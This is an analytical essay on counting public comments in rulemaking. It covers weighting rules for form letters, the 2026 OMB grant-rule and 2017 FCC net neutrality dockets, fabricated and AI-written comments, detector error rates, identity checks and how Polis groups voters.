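With a = 1, the office counts heads. With a = 0, it counts texts, and a group of any size is worth one. A value of 0.5 gives the group the square root of its size. For the 900 people who sign a template and the 100 who write their own letters, the rules give:

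| Rule | Weight of the template | Weight of the individual letters | Signers' share | Signers' effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 1 |
| a = 0.5 | 30 | 100 | 23% | 0.26 |
| a = 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.011 |

The square root is a compromise between counting people to measure preferences and counting texts to collect arguments. An exponent of 0.5 is hard to justify on principle over 0.4 or 0.7, and an office with both purposes would do better to report two numbers than to blend them.

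Under any rule with a < 1, each signer's weight is n^(a − 1), which falls whenever someone else signs. Under the square-root rule, each of 900 signers counts as a thirtieth of a person, and each of 90,000 as a three-hundredth. A campaign can also gain weight under these rules by sending ten different letters instead of one. If the software treats them as separate groups of equal size, the campaign's total weight rises by a factor of 10^(1 − a), which is about 3.2 under the square-root rule and 10 if the office counts each distinct text once.

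With a = 1, the total is the same however the software groups the letters, so splitting gains nothing and the similarity threshold doesn't affect the count. An office that counts people can therefore be fairly relaxed about its threshold, but it has to worry much more about false identities than an office that counts distinct texts, for which the choice of threshold is the bigger concern.

### Discounting people who agree too much

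A more sophisticated argument for discounting copies starts from correlation. If n people each give an estimate of the same quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.1, 900 people are worth about ten independent ones, and so are 9,000, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. This is a good reason to be unimpressed by 900 people who all got their traffic forecast from the same leaflet. It says nothing about how many people a road would harm, since 900 people with the same leaflet still have 900 bedrooms.

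Some proposals build a discount of this kind into how groups fund projects or vote. *Liberal Radicalism* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposes quadratic funding, in which a central pot tops up donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of what people give. If ten people give £1 each, the project receives £100, of which £90 comes from the pot. When donations are equal, funding grows with the square of the number of donors (a = 2). This rewards agreement heavily, and a small group that coordinates can drain the pot.

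Buterin's *Pairwise Coordination Subsidies* (2019) deals with this by splitting the top-up into a part for each pair of donors and multiplying each part by

M ÷ (M + the pair's overlap across all projects)

where M is a constant that the organisers choose. The overlap adds up, over every project that both donors support, the square root of the product of their donations. Suppose M is £1. If the ten donors have only this project in common, each pair's overlap is £1, the factor is a half and the top-up falls from £90 to £45. If the same ten also give £1 each to eight other projects, the overlap is £9, the factor is a tenth and each project gets a £9 top-up. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2022), in *Beyond Collusion Resistance*, extended the approach to what they call plural voting, where information about people's social ties helps determine how much their joint support counts. (This has nothing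 to do with Mill's extra votes for the educated.)

One objection to these rules is that they penalise genuine solidarity. Tenants in a damp building will agree about the damp, and members of a union may vote alike because they persuaded one another. People who depend on a close community could lose influence to people with looser ties, who are often better off. A formula can't distinguish this kind of agreement from collusion, because in both cases people support the same things.

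The objection is much stronger for counting comments than for funding. In Buterin's scheme, the discount only reduces a bonus, and every donor's own pound still reaches the project. A comment count has no bonus. Each person counts as one, so any discount makes each tenant count as less than one. His scheme also relies on a record of how the same people behaved across many projects, whereas someone who comments on a rule may never comment again. The office would have to infer correlation from the text, which mostly shows who used the same template.

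### The 2026 grant-rule docket

The comments on OMB's grant rule show how much the choice of counting rule can matter. Marcum and Haddad used a language model to label each comment's position, then ran a second pass to check the labels and grouped near-identical texts in a separate step. Labelling before grouping is a good order, because a copy edited to reverse a letter's position keeps its own label. Marcum and Haddad found 210 form-letter campaigns. Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments* gives their count as 8,414 form letters, 2,549 of them in support.

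Nearly all the supportive form letters came from one campaign. If the remaining 5,865 form letters all opposed the rule and came from the other 209 campaigns, the totals are roughly:

| Rule | Support | Opposition | Support's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2,900 | 47,900 | 5.7% |
| a = 0.5 | 400 | 42,400–43,200 | 0.9% |
| a = 0 | 350 | 42,300 | 0.8% |

The range for the square-root rule covers every possible split of the opposing letters among campaigns, but the split barely affects the result. The rule reduces support almost as much as merging does, because the square root of 2,549 is only about 50. Even a = 0.8 would reduce support to about 2%.

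Marcum and Haddad describe the opposition as overwhelmingly grassroots, and point out that only about one in eight opposing comments came from a form-letter campaign. But their grouping step could only find campaigns whose comments shared wording. The American Physical Society and the American Geophysical Union gave members online tools to help them write comments, and FASEB had its own comment builder. Comments from these tools could easily pass as individually written. FASEB did tell people to add their own experience before submitting, so many of the comments may have been quite personal. Still, the campaigns' software may explain some of the contrast between opponents who wrote their own comments and supporters who signed a letter.

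STAT and researchers at the University of North Carolina also used a language model to label the posted comments, 52,322 of them by then, and found 95% opposed and only 1% in support. These figures don't fit a count that merged the copies. Merging also puts support at about 1%, but it would have raised the opposition's share to about 99% and left far fewer than 52,322 items. The later date doesn't explain the low support either, because support would still have been about 5.5% even if every comment posted in the meantime had opposed the rule.

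The most likely explanation is that the two analyses labelled comments differently. STAT's percentages leave about 4% of comments neither for nor against the rule, compared with less than 1% for Marcum and Haddad. The big supportive campaign made up 5% of all comments, so a model that labelled its letter as neither for nor against would come very close to STAT's result. A supportive text quoted by Eos, which two people submitted under their own names, shows how this could happen. It calls for stronger checks against fraud and describes them as reasonable steps, but the quoted passage never mentions the proposed rule. This explanation is an inference from the totals, and only a comparison of the two sets of labels could confirm it. If it is right, the label given to one letter, repeated about 2,500 times, changed the reported level of support by a factor of about five.

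A third analysis, by the Washington Post, found that at least 88% of more than 50,000 comments were opposed, according to NASA Watch's *Let's Destroy American Science* (2026). The Post also used AI to label the comments, and reporters checked a sample. All three analyses found overwhelming opposition, but each covered less than a third of the 164,654 comments that OMB had posted by October, and the early comments may not be typical of the rest.

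Nobody outside OMB knows which counting rule it used, if any. McKenzie (2026), in *Proposed Grantmaking Reforms Prompt Huge, Negative Response*, reports that COGR, an association of more than 230 research institutions, asked OMB how it would review the comments and whether it would use AI. OMB didn't answer McKenzie's request for the same information. COGR made its request in a 153-page submission, which counts as one comment whether OMB counts distinct texts or submissions.

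### A public total that mixed people with submissions

The total on Regulations.gov had a different flaw. The site added the number of people that commenters claimed to represent to the number of submissions, and one field let a single commenter claim up to 999,999. The site explained the count in a list of frequently asked questions several clicks away, and even specialists missed it. Only days before their test on the Bureau of Land Management docket, Marcum and Haddad had written that more than 200,000 comments on the OMB rule were waiting to be published. Once they understood the field, they argued in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (Haddad and Marcum, 2026) that no such backlog existed and that the true total was probably close to the 50,000 or so already posted. They were right to distrust the reported 500,000, but their estimate was less than a third of the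 number eventually posted.

The General Services Administration removed the field in September and, six days later, relabelled the total as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones. It didn't correct the old figures. When Marcum and Haddad checked in October, the test docket still showed 1,037,743 received against 4,477 posted, and the OMB docket showed 496,606 against 164,654. They also compared the two numbers for a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. Most matched closely. The exceptions included a Copyright Office rule about paying royalties online, with 91,510 comments received and none posted. They can't prove that anyone inflated these totals, but they couldn't think of another explanation. The posted figures can change too, as STAT's *Comments on OMB research rule mysteriously removed from federal website* (2026)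 found in August.

A large number in that field could be accurate. An organisation that delivers a petition with 50,000 signatures represents 50,000 people, and it could use the field to report that. Devin Judge-Lord, a political scientist who studies comment campaigns, argued this in a reply to Haddad and Marcum. He had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 listed as containing more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only where no legitimate organisation backed the file. Groups with a reputation to protect don't want an agency they are lobbying to catch them lying.

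Judge-Lord also warned that if bulk uploads no longer raise the count, organisations will send their supporters to the site one by one. This would make commenting harder for the supporters and leave officials with a bigger mess, in which more comments get lost. He would allow bulk uploads only from official organisations, perhaps by asking for a tax ID number, and would encourage those organisations to use them.

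Under the new label, a petition with 50,000 signatures counts as one submission and 50,000 identical emails count as 50,000, which gives campaigns an incentive to send emails instead of petitions. This works against ACUS's suggestion that agencies welcome comments with multiple signatures, which make a docket easier to navigate. The case for requiring a tax ID is weaker, because it would exclude informal groups, such as neighbours fighting a quarry, and would prove only that an organisation exists, not that its members agreed to anything. The site could instead show submissions and claimed signatures as two separate totals and name whoever claimed the signatures.

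### Who runs mass campaigns, and whether agencies respond

If an office merges copies, it disadvantages the organisations that depend on them. In *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord identified these organisations by matching millions of comments from 2005 to 2020 to campaigns, using text-analysis methods like those that detect plagiarism, and by coding the groups behind them partly by hand. Just 100 advocacy organisations mobilised more than 80% of all the comments. Most were public interest groups that lobby in the same coalitions. Astroturfing, where a few sponsors fake broad support, was rare and appeared almost exclusively in response to a large public interest campaign.

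The large campaigning groups mostly lean towards the Democrats. Judge-Lord found that most commenters supported draft rules under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump. Over that period, merging copies would generally have reduced the visible support for Democratic rules and the visible opposition to Republican ones. In the OMB docket, merging instead reduced the visible support for a Trump administration rule, because its supporters were the ones who relied on a single letter. An office therefore can't know in advance which side merging will hurt.

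*Public Pressure* cites a 2020 study by Balla and colleagues, who found that the EPA cited form letters less often than comments by lawyers and other professional advocates, and that form letters were less associated with changes in policy. This fits the EPA's guidance, in which the agency tells commenters that commenting isn't a vote and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters.

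But the comparison can't show that numbers have no influence. Form letters usually give an agency less to cite, whatever it thinks of the people who sent them. Judge-Lord also argues against judging the letters separately from the lobbying they support. Nearly all campaigns accompany a more sophisticated effort by the same organisation or its allies. If 50,000 letters make officials read the sponsor's technical comment more carefully, the comparison will count the result as the technical comment's influence. Many campaigns also aim to attract attention and build strength for later fights, and a study of a single rule would miss those effects.

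### Posting one copy

The usual way to handle copies in a public docket is to post one and say how many there were. ACUS suggested this in 2021 as one approach agencies may wish to consider, with several conditions. Commenters should be able to check that their comment arrived. The agency should explain how it chose what to display, and any total it reports should include the copies. If it has the resources, it should also report the number of copies separately and consider giving the public access to all of them. A bill that the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) analysed would have written a similar option into law, with a duty to disclose the size of each campaign. In October 2026, ACUS asked for public comments on how agencies process public comments, as Marcum and Paine note.

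The advantage of this arrangement is that the agency doesn't have to choose a value of a. Officials can read the letter once for its argument and check the count to see how many people sent it. This works only if the count stays attached to the letter in every later summary and spreadsheet. An analyst who downloads the posted comments and counts the rows has unknowingly set a = 0.

The EPA already posts one sample and a count for each campaign whose copies arrive separately. Its draft rule on which waters federal law protects had received 121,798 submissions when comments closed in October 2026, but the agency posted only 2,095. Marcum and Haddad found that 47 of the posted records each represent a mass campaign, and these campaigns probably account for much of the gap. A researcher who compared posted comments across agencies would therefore badly underestimate public interest in this rule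 relative to one for which the agency posts every copy.

The EPA's practice also depends on how the letters arrive. If a thousand people each email the same letter, EPA policy is to post one copy and the total. If an organisation gathers those emails and submits them as a package, the agency posts all of them and the same total. It posts only one sample of a paper form letter or postcard, even when the copies arrive in a bundle, but it posts every handwritten letter in a bundle. A campaign that knows the policy can therefore choose whether the docket shows one copy of its emailed letter or all of them.

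## Telling organised campaigns from fabricated ones

An office that finds a group of matching letters can't tell from the match alone whether the people named on them agreed to send them. Some may be real supporters who signed a template or asked a chatbot to write a letter for them. Others may be invented, or may be real people whose names were used without their consent. Software easily confuses these cases because it can use only the text and a few details about how each letter arrived.

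*Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020), a Technology Policy Institute paper on the net neutrality comments, treats the sender's identity as decisive. Even a letter assembled from a menu of interchangeable phrases isn't necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the phrases and signed their own name. Comments under made-up names or misused identities always are. How much weight each should lose depends on what the office wants the comments for:

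| Who is behind the comment | Collecting arguments | Measuring preferences | Giving people a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person using a template | Count the argument once | Full weight | Full weight |
| Real person using AI to write | Count the argument once, and check its facts | Full weight | Full weight |
| Real name used without consent | Keep the argument, ignore the testimony | None | None, but tell the person |
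| Invented person | Keep the argument, ignore the testimony | None | None |

An argument can be right even if the person making it is invented. If a fabricated engineer points out a real error in a draft rule, the office should still fix it. But testimony depends on the witness, so a made-up patient's account of living with asthma beside a motorway is worthless as evidence.

An office also has to avoid punishing people whose names a campaign has stolen. If it keeps only one comment per name, they could lose the comments they wrote themselves. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) mentions people whose identities someone had used to file comments, often against their own views.

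### The FCC docket of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received 21.7 million online comments between late April and the end of August. A Pew Research Center study, *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017), found that only 6% of them were unique. The seven most common texts made up 38% of the total. Almost 17,000 commenters gave their name as "Net Neutrality". The FCC had a procedure for confirming email addresses, but only 3% of the comments had definitely gone through it.

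The FCC repealed the rules that December, although New York's Attorney General was already investigating the comments and had asked it to wait. The findings came out in May 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that nearly 18 million of more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million of the fake comments, all for repeal. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover".

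In one case, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, the industry group hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm. The firm said its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to lend their names, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and contact details from stolen records dumped online, and most of the rest from an earlier campaign. Three other companies, responsible for about 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. The Attorney General found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

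On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, and investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million, many of which used foreign addresses.

### How the majority changed with the filter

While the docket was still open, the consulting firm Emprata counted the comments under several filters. Eggerton's *BFA Study* identifies the client as Broadband for America, which also paid for the 8.5 million fake comments. Emprata nevertheless says in *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket* that any conclusion depends on which comments the reader considers real.

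In *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (HackerNoon, 2017), data scientist Jeff Kao grouped comments by meaning and set aside every campaign he could find, which left fewer than 800,000. In a random sample of 1,000 of these, he found three that clearly favoured repeal.

| Comments counted | Against repeal | For repeal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 39% |
| All except those from disposable email domains | 38% | 61% |
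| The same, also without foreign addresses | 30% | 70% |
| Each distinct text once | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Kao's comments from outside any campaign | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| All except those the Attorney General found fake | about 97% | about 3% |

The last row is a rough estimate. It subtracts 9.3 million fake comments from Emprata's total of 13.1 million against repeal, and 8.5 million from its total of 8.6 million for repeal. That leaves about 3.8 million against and 100,000 for, but the 100,000 is a small difference between two large, rounded numbers.

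Excluding comments from disposable email domains reverses the majority, although the filter sounds neutral. It removes 7.75 million comments, nearly all of them against repeal and probably mostly the work of the 19-year-old. It keeps the fake comments supporting repeal, which were filed under stolen identities, because they came with ordinary email addresses.

Checking postal addresses would have had a similar bias. Emprata could match 84% of the addresses it sampled from comments for repeal, but only 68% of those from comments against it. Someone who fabricates comments using real people's details will submit valid addresses, while a genuine commenter may mistype theirs or leave it out.

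Counting only distinct texts gives a result much closer to the one obtained by removing the known fakes, but partly by luck. It discards comments from real people who signed templates, and it would have failed if the fabricators had varied their wording more. Kao found that one pro-repeal campaign had produced 1.3 million comments from a single letter by swapping in synonyms, and an exact-match filter would have counted nearly all of them as distinct.

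### What each signal misses

On July 19, 2017, the FCC logged 475,482 comments in a single second, almost all of them for net neutrality. Hitlin and colleagues treated such bursts as a sign of automation. Fight for the Future, the campaign group behind the website that supplied the text, disagreed. Its *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) explains that the comments arrived together as a spreadsheet, through a bulk-upload option that the agency had encouraged groups to use. Both accounts can be true, because a computer can deliver half a million letters at once on behalf of half a million real people. The timing therefore can't establish whether anyone agreed to the comments. A burst of 86,237 comments on May 24 looks more like fabrication, because all of them followed the same pattern yet no two were identical, whereas people who sign a template usually leave many exact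 copies.

Shared or temporary email addresses are also ambiguous evidence. Hitlin and colleagues found that 57% of the comments came with either a temporary address or one that appeared on another comment. But couples share accounts, and some campaign platforms send everyone's letters from the same address. The FCC also warned commenters that it would publish their details, which gave honest people a reason to use a temporary address.

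Similar wording is poor evidence of fraud. Education Week (2018) notes that many people did choose to send the form letters the FCC received. The settings used to group similar comments also matter. Emprata's most common text was a one-sentence plea for strong net neutrality, with 7.6 million copies. Pew's list of the most common texts omits it and starts with a longer letter that had 2.8 million copies. This may be because the short comments ended with different names, which could easily push the similarity between two of them below Pew's threshold of 0.95.

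Asking the people named on the comments whether they sent them is the closest thing to a direct test of fabrication. The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 of them, and 72% said they hadn't posted the comment. A project at Startup Policy Lab emailed a random sample of 450,000. Among those who replied, 88% of people named on comments supporting repeal said they hadn't sent them, compared with 4% of people named on comments supporting net neutrality.

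The 4% was badly misleading. On the Attorney General's later figures, around 70% of the comments for net neutrality were fake. Many of the survey's emails bounced because the supposed senders were invented, so the replies came overwhelmingly from real supporters. A survey like this can detect stolen identities but not invented ones. Some real senders will also have forgotten clicking a button to send a comment months earlier.

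The Attorney General's office got further because it could examine internal documents and records of consent. An agency without those powers can still require anyone who uploads comments in bulk to keep proof of consent, and then ask a sample of the people named whether they consented. It shouldn't rely on the paperwork alone, because the advertising firm had fabricated all or nearly all of its consent records in at least three other campaigns.

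### Comments written with AI

Chatbots have made it harder to recognise a campaign by its wording. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a July report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, examines how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) handles comments. A 2023 proposal about digital asset transactions, such as cryptocurrency sales, has 44,821 posted comments. Some commenters said they had used AI, and others complained that the agency was being spammed with AI-written submissions. IRS officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point.

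The IRS has software that finds duplicate and near-duplicate comments, which helped with this docket. But officials have used it on only about five proposed rules. They keep it for rules they expect to end up in court, and even then they sometimes find manual review quicker. In January 2026 they said they had no way to identify comments written with AI. The IRS also has no policy on such comments, or on mass comments of any kind. GAO has recommended that it adopt one and lists the recommendation as open.

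The lack of a policy is a bigger problem than the lack of a detector. Officials said they have to consider unique comments whether or not AI wrote them, which is the right approach if they want arguments. They also said the volume hadn't substantially changed their timetable and that they had enough staff at the time. But they haven't settled whether 500 differently worded versions of one point are 500 unique comments or one argument. ACUS's 2021 advice to flag computer-generated comments doesn't help much, because ACUS meant cases where software both writes the comment and contacts the agency in the person's place. The advice doesn't cover someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and sends it herself.

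A case in Southern California shows how easily people run AI and fabrication together. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against rules that would have favoured electric heaters over gas ones. More than 20,000 opposing comments had arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times story under a new headline, admits in the text that nobody knows how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied that it used any, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

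Whether the senders consented matters more. The agency contacted 172 of the people named. Two confirmed their comments, three knew nothing about them, and the other 167 didn't reply. The share who never agreed could be anywhere from 2% to 99%, so the agency was right to call this inconclusive.

Other clues suggest fabrication but don't prove it. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted, and several messages under different names came from one CiviClick address. But CiviClick says it contacted over half a million people, so a 4% response rate would have produced 20,000 genuine messages. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's Attorney General to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which supported the rules.

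People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. It is hard to say how much, because a federal prosecutor had also threatened the board with a legal challenge.

Similar complaints have arisen elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders hadn't sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against air-quality rules.

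Ohio's Power Siting Board refused a permit for a large solar farm in March 2026 because of local opposition, even though dozens of the opposing comments appeared to give false names or addresses. Kowalski, in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*, reports the board's view that opposition was substantial regardless. The developer did its own count without duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable comments, and found that nearly half of those from nearby towns supported the project. The developer had an obvious interest in that result, and its decision to exclude anonymous comments may have removed real residents who withheld their names to avoid falling out with neighbours.

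### When half the flags are wrong

Suppose an office receives 10,000 submissions and 5% of them are fabricated. Its detector catches 90% of the fabricated ones and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It therefore flags 450 of the 500 fabricated submissions and 475 of the 9,500 real ones. More than half of the flagged submissions are real, even though both error rates seem low.

The result depends heavily on how common fabrication is. If b is the fabricated share, s the share of fakes that the detector catches and f the share of real submissions it wrongly flags, then

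share of flags that are correct = bs ÷ (bs + (1 − b)f)

Here is the same detector on three dockets of 10,000, the last with roughly the share of fakes that the Attorney General found at the FCC:

| Fabricated share | Fakes flagged | Real ones flagged | Flags that are correct | Fakes among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 0.6% |
| 82% | 7,380 | 90 | 99% | 32% |

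On a docket like the FCC's, almost every flag would be correct, but about a third of the comments left after deletion would still be fake. On a docket with few fakes, automatic deletion does more harm than good, so a flag justifies only contacting the sender. Judge-Lord's finding that astroturfing was rare from 2005 to 2020 suggests that most dockets had few fakes, at least before chatbots.

The 475 real people probably won't be a random selection. Many offices will be tempted to use an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether software wrote a passage, often by how predictable the wording is. People writing in a second language tend to have a smaller vocabulary and use more predictable phrases. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On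 average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they made few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren.

More recent results are better. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, built detectors from a large set of graduate admission essays and found no bias against non-native speakers. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared commercial products and found that the best one had error rates close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. So the 61% figure no longer describes the best tools, though an office that picks a cheap one may still get a similar rate.

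Even a modest bias in the detector can reduce the weight of one group's comments. Suppose that 950 of the 9,500 real commenters write in a second language and the detector wrongly flags 20% of them, or 190 people. It also wrongly flags 285 of the other 8,550 commenters, or 3.3%. Second-language writers make up 10% of the real commenters but 40% of those wrongly flagged. If the office deletes every flagged submission, the effective weight of second-language writers falls to about 0.84.

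Even a perfect AI-text detector couldn't reliably separate fabricated comments from real ones. The millions of fake comments sent to the FCC predate ChatGPT, and some of the people who commented on the digital-asset rule said openly that they had used AI. People who find formal English difficult are among those with most to gain from a chatbot's help, so a flawless detector could reduce the weight given to their comments, just as a biased one could.

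### If anyone can vote more than once

In social choice theory, a voting rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can ever benefit from casting extra votes under other names. Simply counting votes fails this test, since each extra vote helps. Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, asked which false-name-proof rules also treat all options alike and never make a voter better off by not voting.

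For two options, A and B, let p(a, b) be the probability that A wins when A gets a votes and B gets b.

- If extra votes never help, an A supporter who has already voted can't gain by adding another vote. So p(a + 1, b) can't be higher than p(a, b) once a is at least 1.
- If voting never hurts, p(a + 1, b) can't be lower than p(a, b) either. So the two are equal, and additional votes for A change nothing after the first.
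- The same reasoning applies to B. As long as each side has at least one vote, the result must be the same as with one vote each, and equal treatment makes that a coin toss.

The most responsive rule of this kind therefore picks an option if everybody agrees on it and otherwise tosses a coin, even when the vote is a million to one. With three or more options, the best available rule is hardly better, because it draws two of them at random and applies the same test to that pair.

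No agency would run a consultation this way, and none needs to, because the theorem assumes that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) shows that if each extra vote has a cost, the best false-name-proof rule for two options picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The result is much weaker if a group can share the costs. In the FCC case, which was closer to this, an industry group paid about 50 cents per fake comment. An office that only collects arguments avoids the problem, provided it recognises the same argument in different words.

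### Checking identity

Identity checks make it harder to cast extra votes, but also harder to cast the first. A mild check, such as a confirmation link sent by email, would stop most people from commenting with someone else's email address, though not with a disposable one. The Southern California agency is considering a secure portal for comments. A stronger check might require an official document or proof of address, which could make sense where only residents' views count, as with a local planning decision.

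Stronger checks keep out more real people. Some don't have the documents, and others won't show them to a government they distrust. An employee who knows that her company is breaking a safety rule may have the best evidence in the docket and the most to lose by signing her comment. If two constituencies each make up half of the people trying to comment, and 90% of one but only 60% of the other complete the check, their effective weights become 1.2 and 0.8. The docket would look cleaner, but the office would have no record of the people who gave up.

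As a compromise, the agency could verify people privately and let them stay anonymous in public. This protects an employee whose boss might object to her comment, but only if she trusts the agency to keep her name safe. The agency could also accept unverified comments and report them in a separate total. In any case, it should send a message to every address given on a comment so that the recipient can disown the comment. This takes little effort and excludes nobody for ignoring the message, but it doesn't detect comments submitted under invented names.

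Telling organised campaigns from fabricated ones isn't worth much trouble if the office wants evidence, because it can check a claim without knowing who made it. If it wants to measure preferences, a survey of randomly chosen residents usually works better than a stricter comment form. The office draws the names itself, so inventing people doesn't produce more invitations.

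## Drawing the groups whose agreement is measured

Once an office has dealt with fabricated submissions, it can count how many people support each proposal, but the total doesn't show who they are. A proposal with 60% support may appeal to people of every outlook or only to one large faction. Some tools therefore divide participants into groups and look for *bridging* proposals, which win support from people who otherwise disagree. Which proposals count as bridging depends on how the tool draws the groups.

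### Categories and clusters

An office can fix the groups before anyone answers, for example as residents, businesses and outside experts, or as one group per country. Remesh, a platform the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, typically works this way. In one project the groups were Israelis and Palestinians. Remesh scores a proposal by its approval rate in whichever group likes it least (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026, *The Structure of Bridging*).

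Fixed categories are easy to announce and to challenge, and an office can compare their sizes with census figures. But they may miss the main disagreement, since residents may disagree with each other about parking more than they disagree with local businesses. Some people also fit two categories. If the office counts a café owner who lives above her shop as both a resident and a business, her opinion counts twice.

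The alternative is to let software find clusters of people who vote alike. The best-known example is Polis, an open-source platform. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) notes that governments in Taiwan, Finland and the UK have used it, as has Anthropic. Nobody has to declare an identity, and the groups reflect disagreements that people have expressed, but only about the statements they were given to vote on. If a consultation about a bus route includes no statement on wheelchair access, wheelchair users won't show up as a group, however strongly they feel about it.

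The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group*, a page by the non-profit behind Polis, accepts that there is no one "right way" to find groups. It mentions a middle course of defining them by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements. This makes it clear what divides the groups, but it lets whoever picks the statements decide how people are grouped.

### How Polis turns votes into groups

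Polis shows participants short statements one at a time, and participants vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with the votes.

Polis groups participants using a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement is +1, disagreement is −1 and a pass is 0. Most cells are empty. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern et al., 2022) reports that the average participant in a Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan voted on 10.57 of the 197 statements, or about 5%. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agree, 20 disagree and 20 pass, the average is 0.4, so the software treats everyone who never saw the statement as a mild supporter when it forms the groups.

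Polis leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements, unless they voted on every statement available to them. This could exclude many people, because in the 119 conversations that Gelauff analysed, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and fewer than one in ten came back for another. The minimum gives more influence to people with the time and patience to keep voting.

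Next, the software reduces each row to a point on a flat map. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the votes vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation. People who cast few votes would land near the centre, because their rows consist mostly of averages. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's position by

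√(number of statements ÷ number the person voted on)

For someone who voted on 11 of 197 statements, the factor is about 4.2.

An algorithm called k-means then forms the groups. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number with the best silhouette score, which compares people's distance from their own group with their distance from the next nearest one. A new number must score best four times in a row before Polis adopts it. Because the minimum is two groups, Polis divides participants even when they agree about nearly everything.

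Finally, Polis gives each statement a score called *group-informed consensus*. For every group it calculates

smoothed agreement rate = (agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)

and then it multiplies the rates of all the groups together. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the rate. The added 1 and 2 pull rates towards a half when there are few votes. If only three members of a small group see a statement and they all agree, the group's rate is 0.8. If none of them sees it, the rate is 0.5, which is better than the group would have given a statement it disliked.

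### How a third group reverses a ranking

Suppose that 1,000 people take part, 800 of them in group A and 200 in group B. Statement X has 90% agreement in A and 30% in B, while statement Y has 60% in both. A head count ranks X first, by 780 supporters to 600. Group-informed consensus ranks Y first, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. (Smoothing barely affects numbers this large.)

Now suppose the software splits A into two groups of 400 with identical views. X scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 and Y scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Although nobody has changed their mind, X leads again because A's opinion now enters the product twice.

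| Rule | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | 78% | 60% | X |
| Group-informed consensus, groups A and B | 0.27 | 0.36 | Y |
| Group-informed consensus, A split in two | 0.243 | 0.216 | X |
| Lowest rate in any group | 0.30 | 0.60 | Y |
| Size-weighted mean | 0.72 | 0.60 | X |

The last two rules give the same answer whether or not A splits. Remesh's rule uses only the least favourable group's rate, so a second copy of A makes no difference. The size-weighted mean, one of a family that Blair and colleagues study, raises each group's rate to the power of its share of participants before multiplying, which for X gives 0.9^0.8 × 0.3^0.2. If A splits in half, each half contributes 0.9^0.4, and their product is still 0.9^0.8. But this rule gives B only a fifth of the influence, so it protects much less against a majority.

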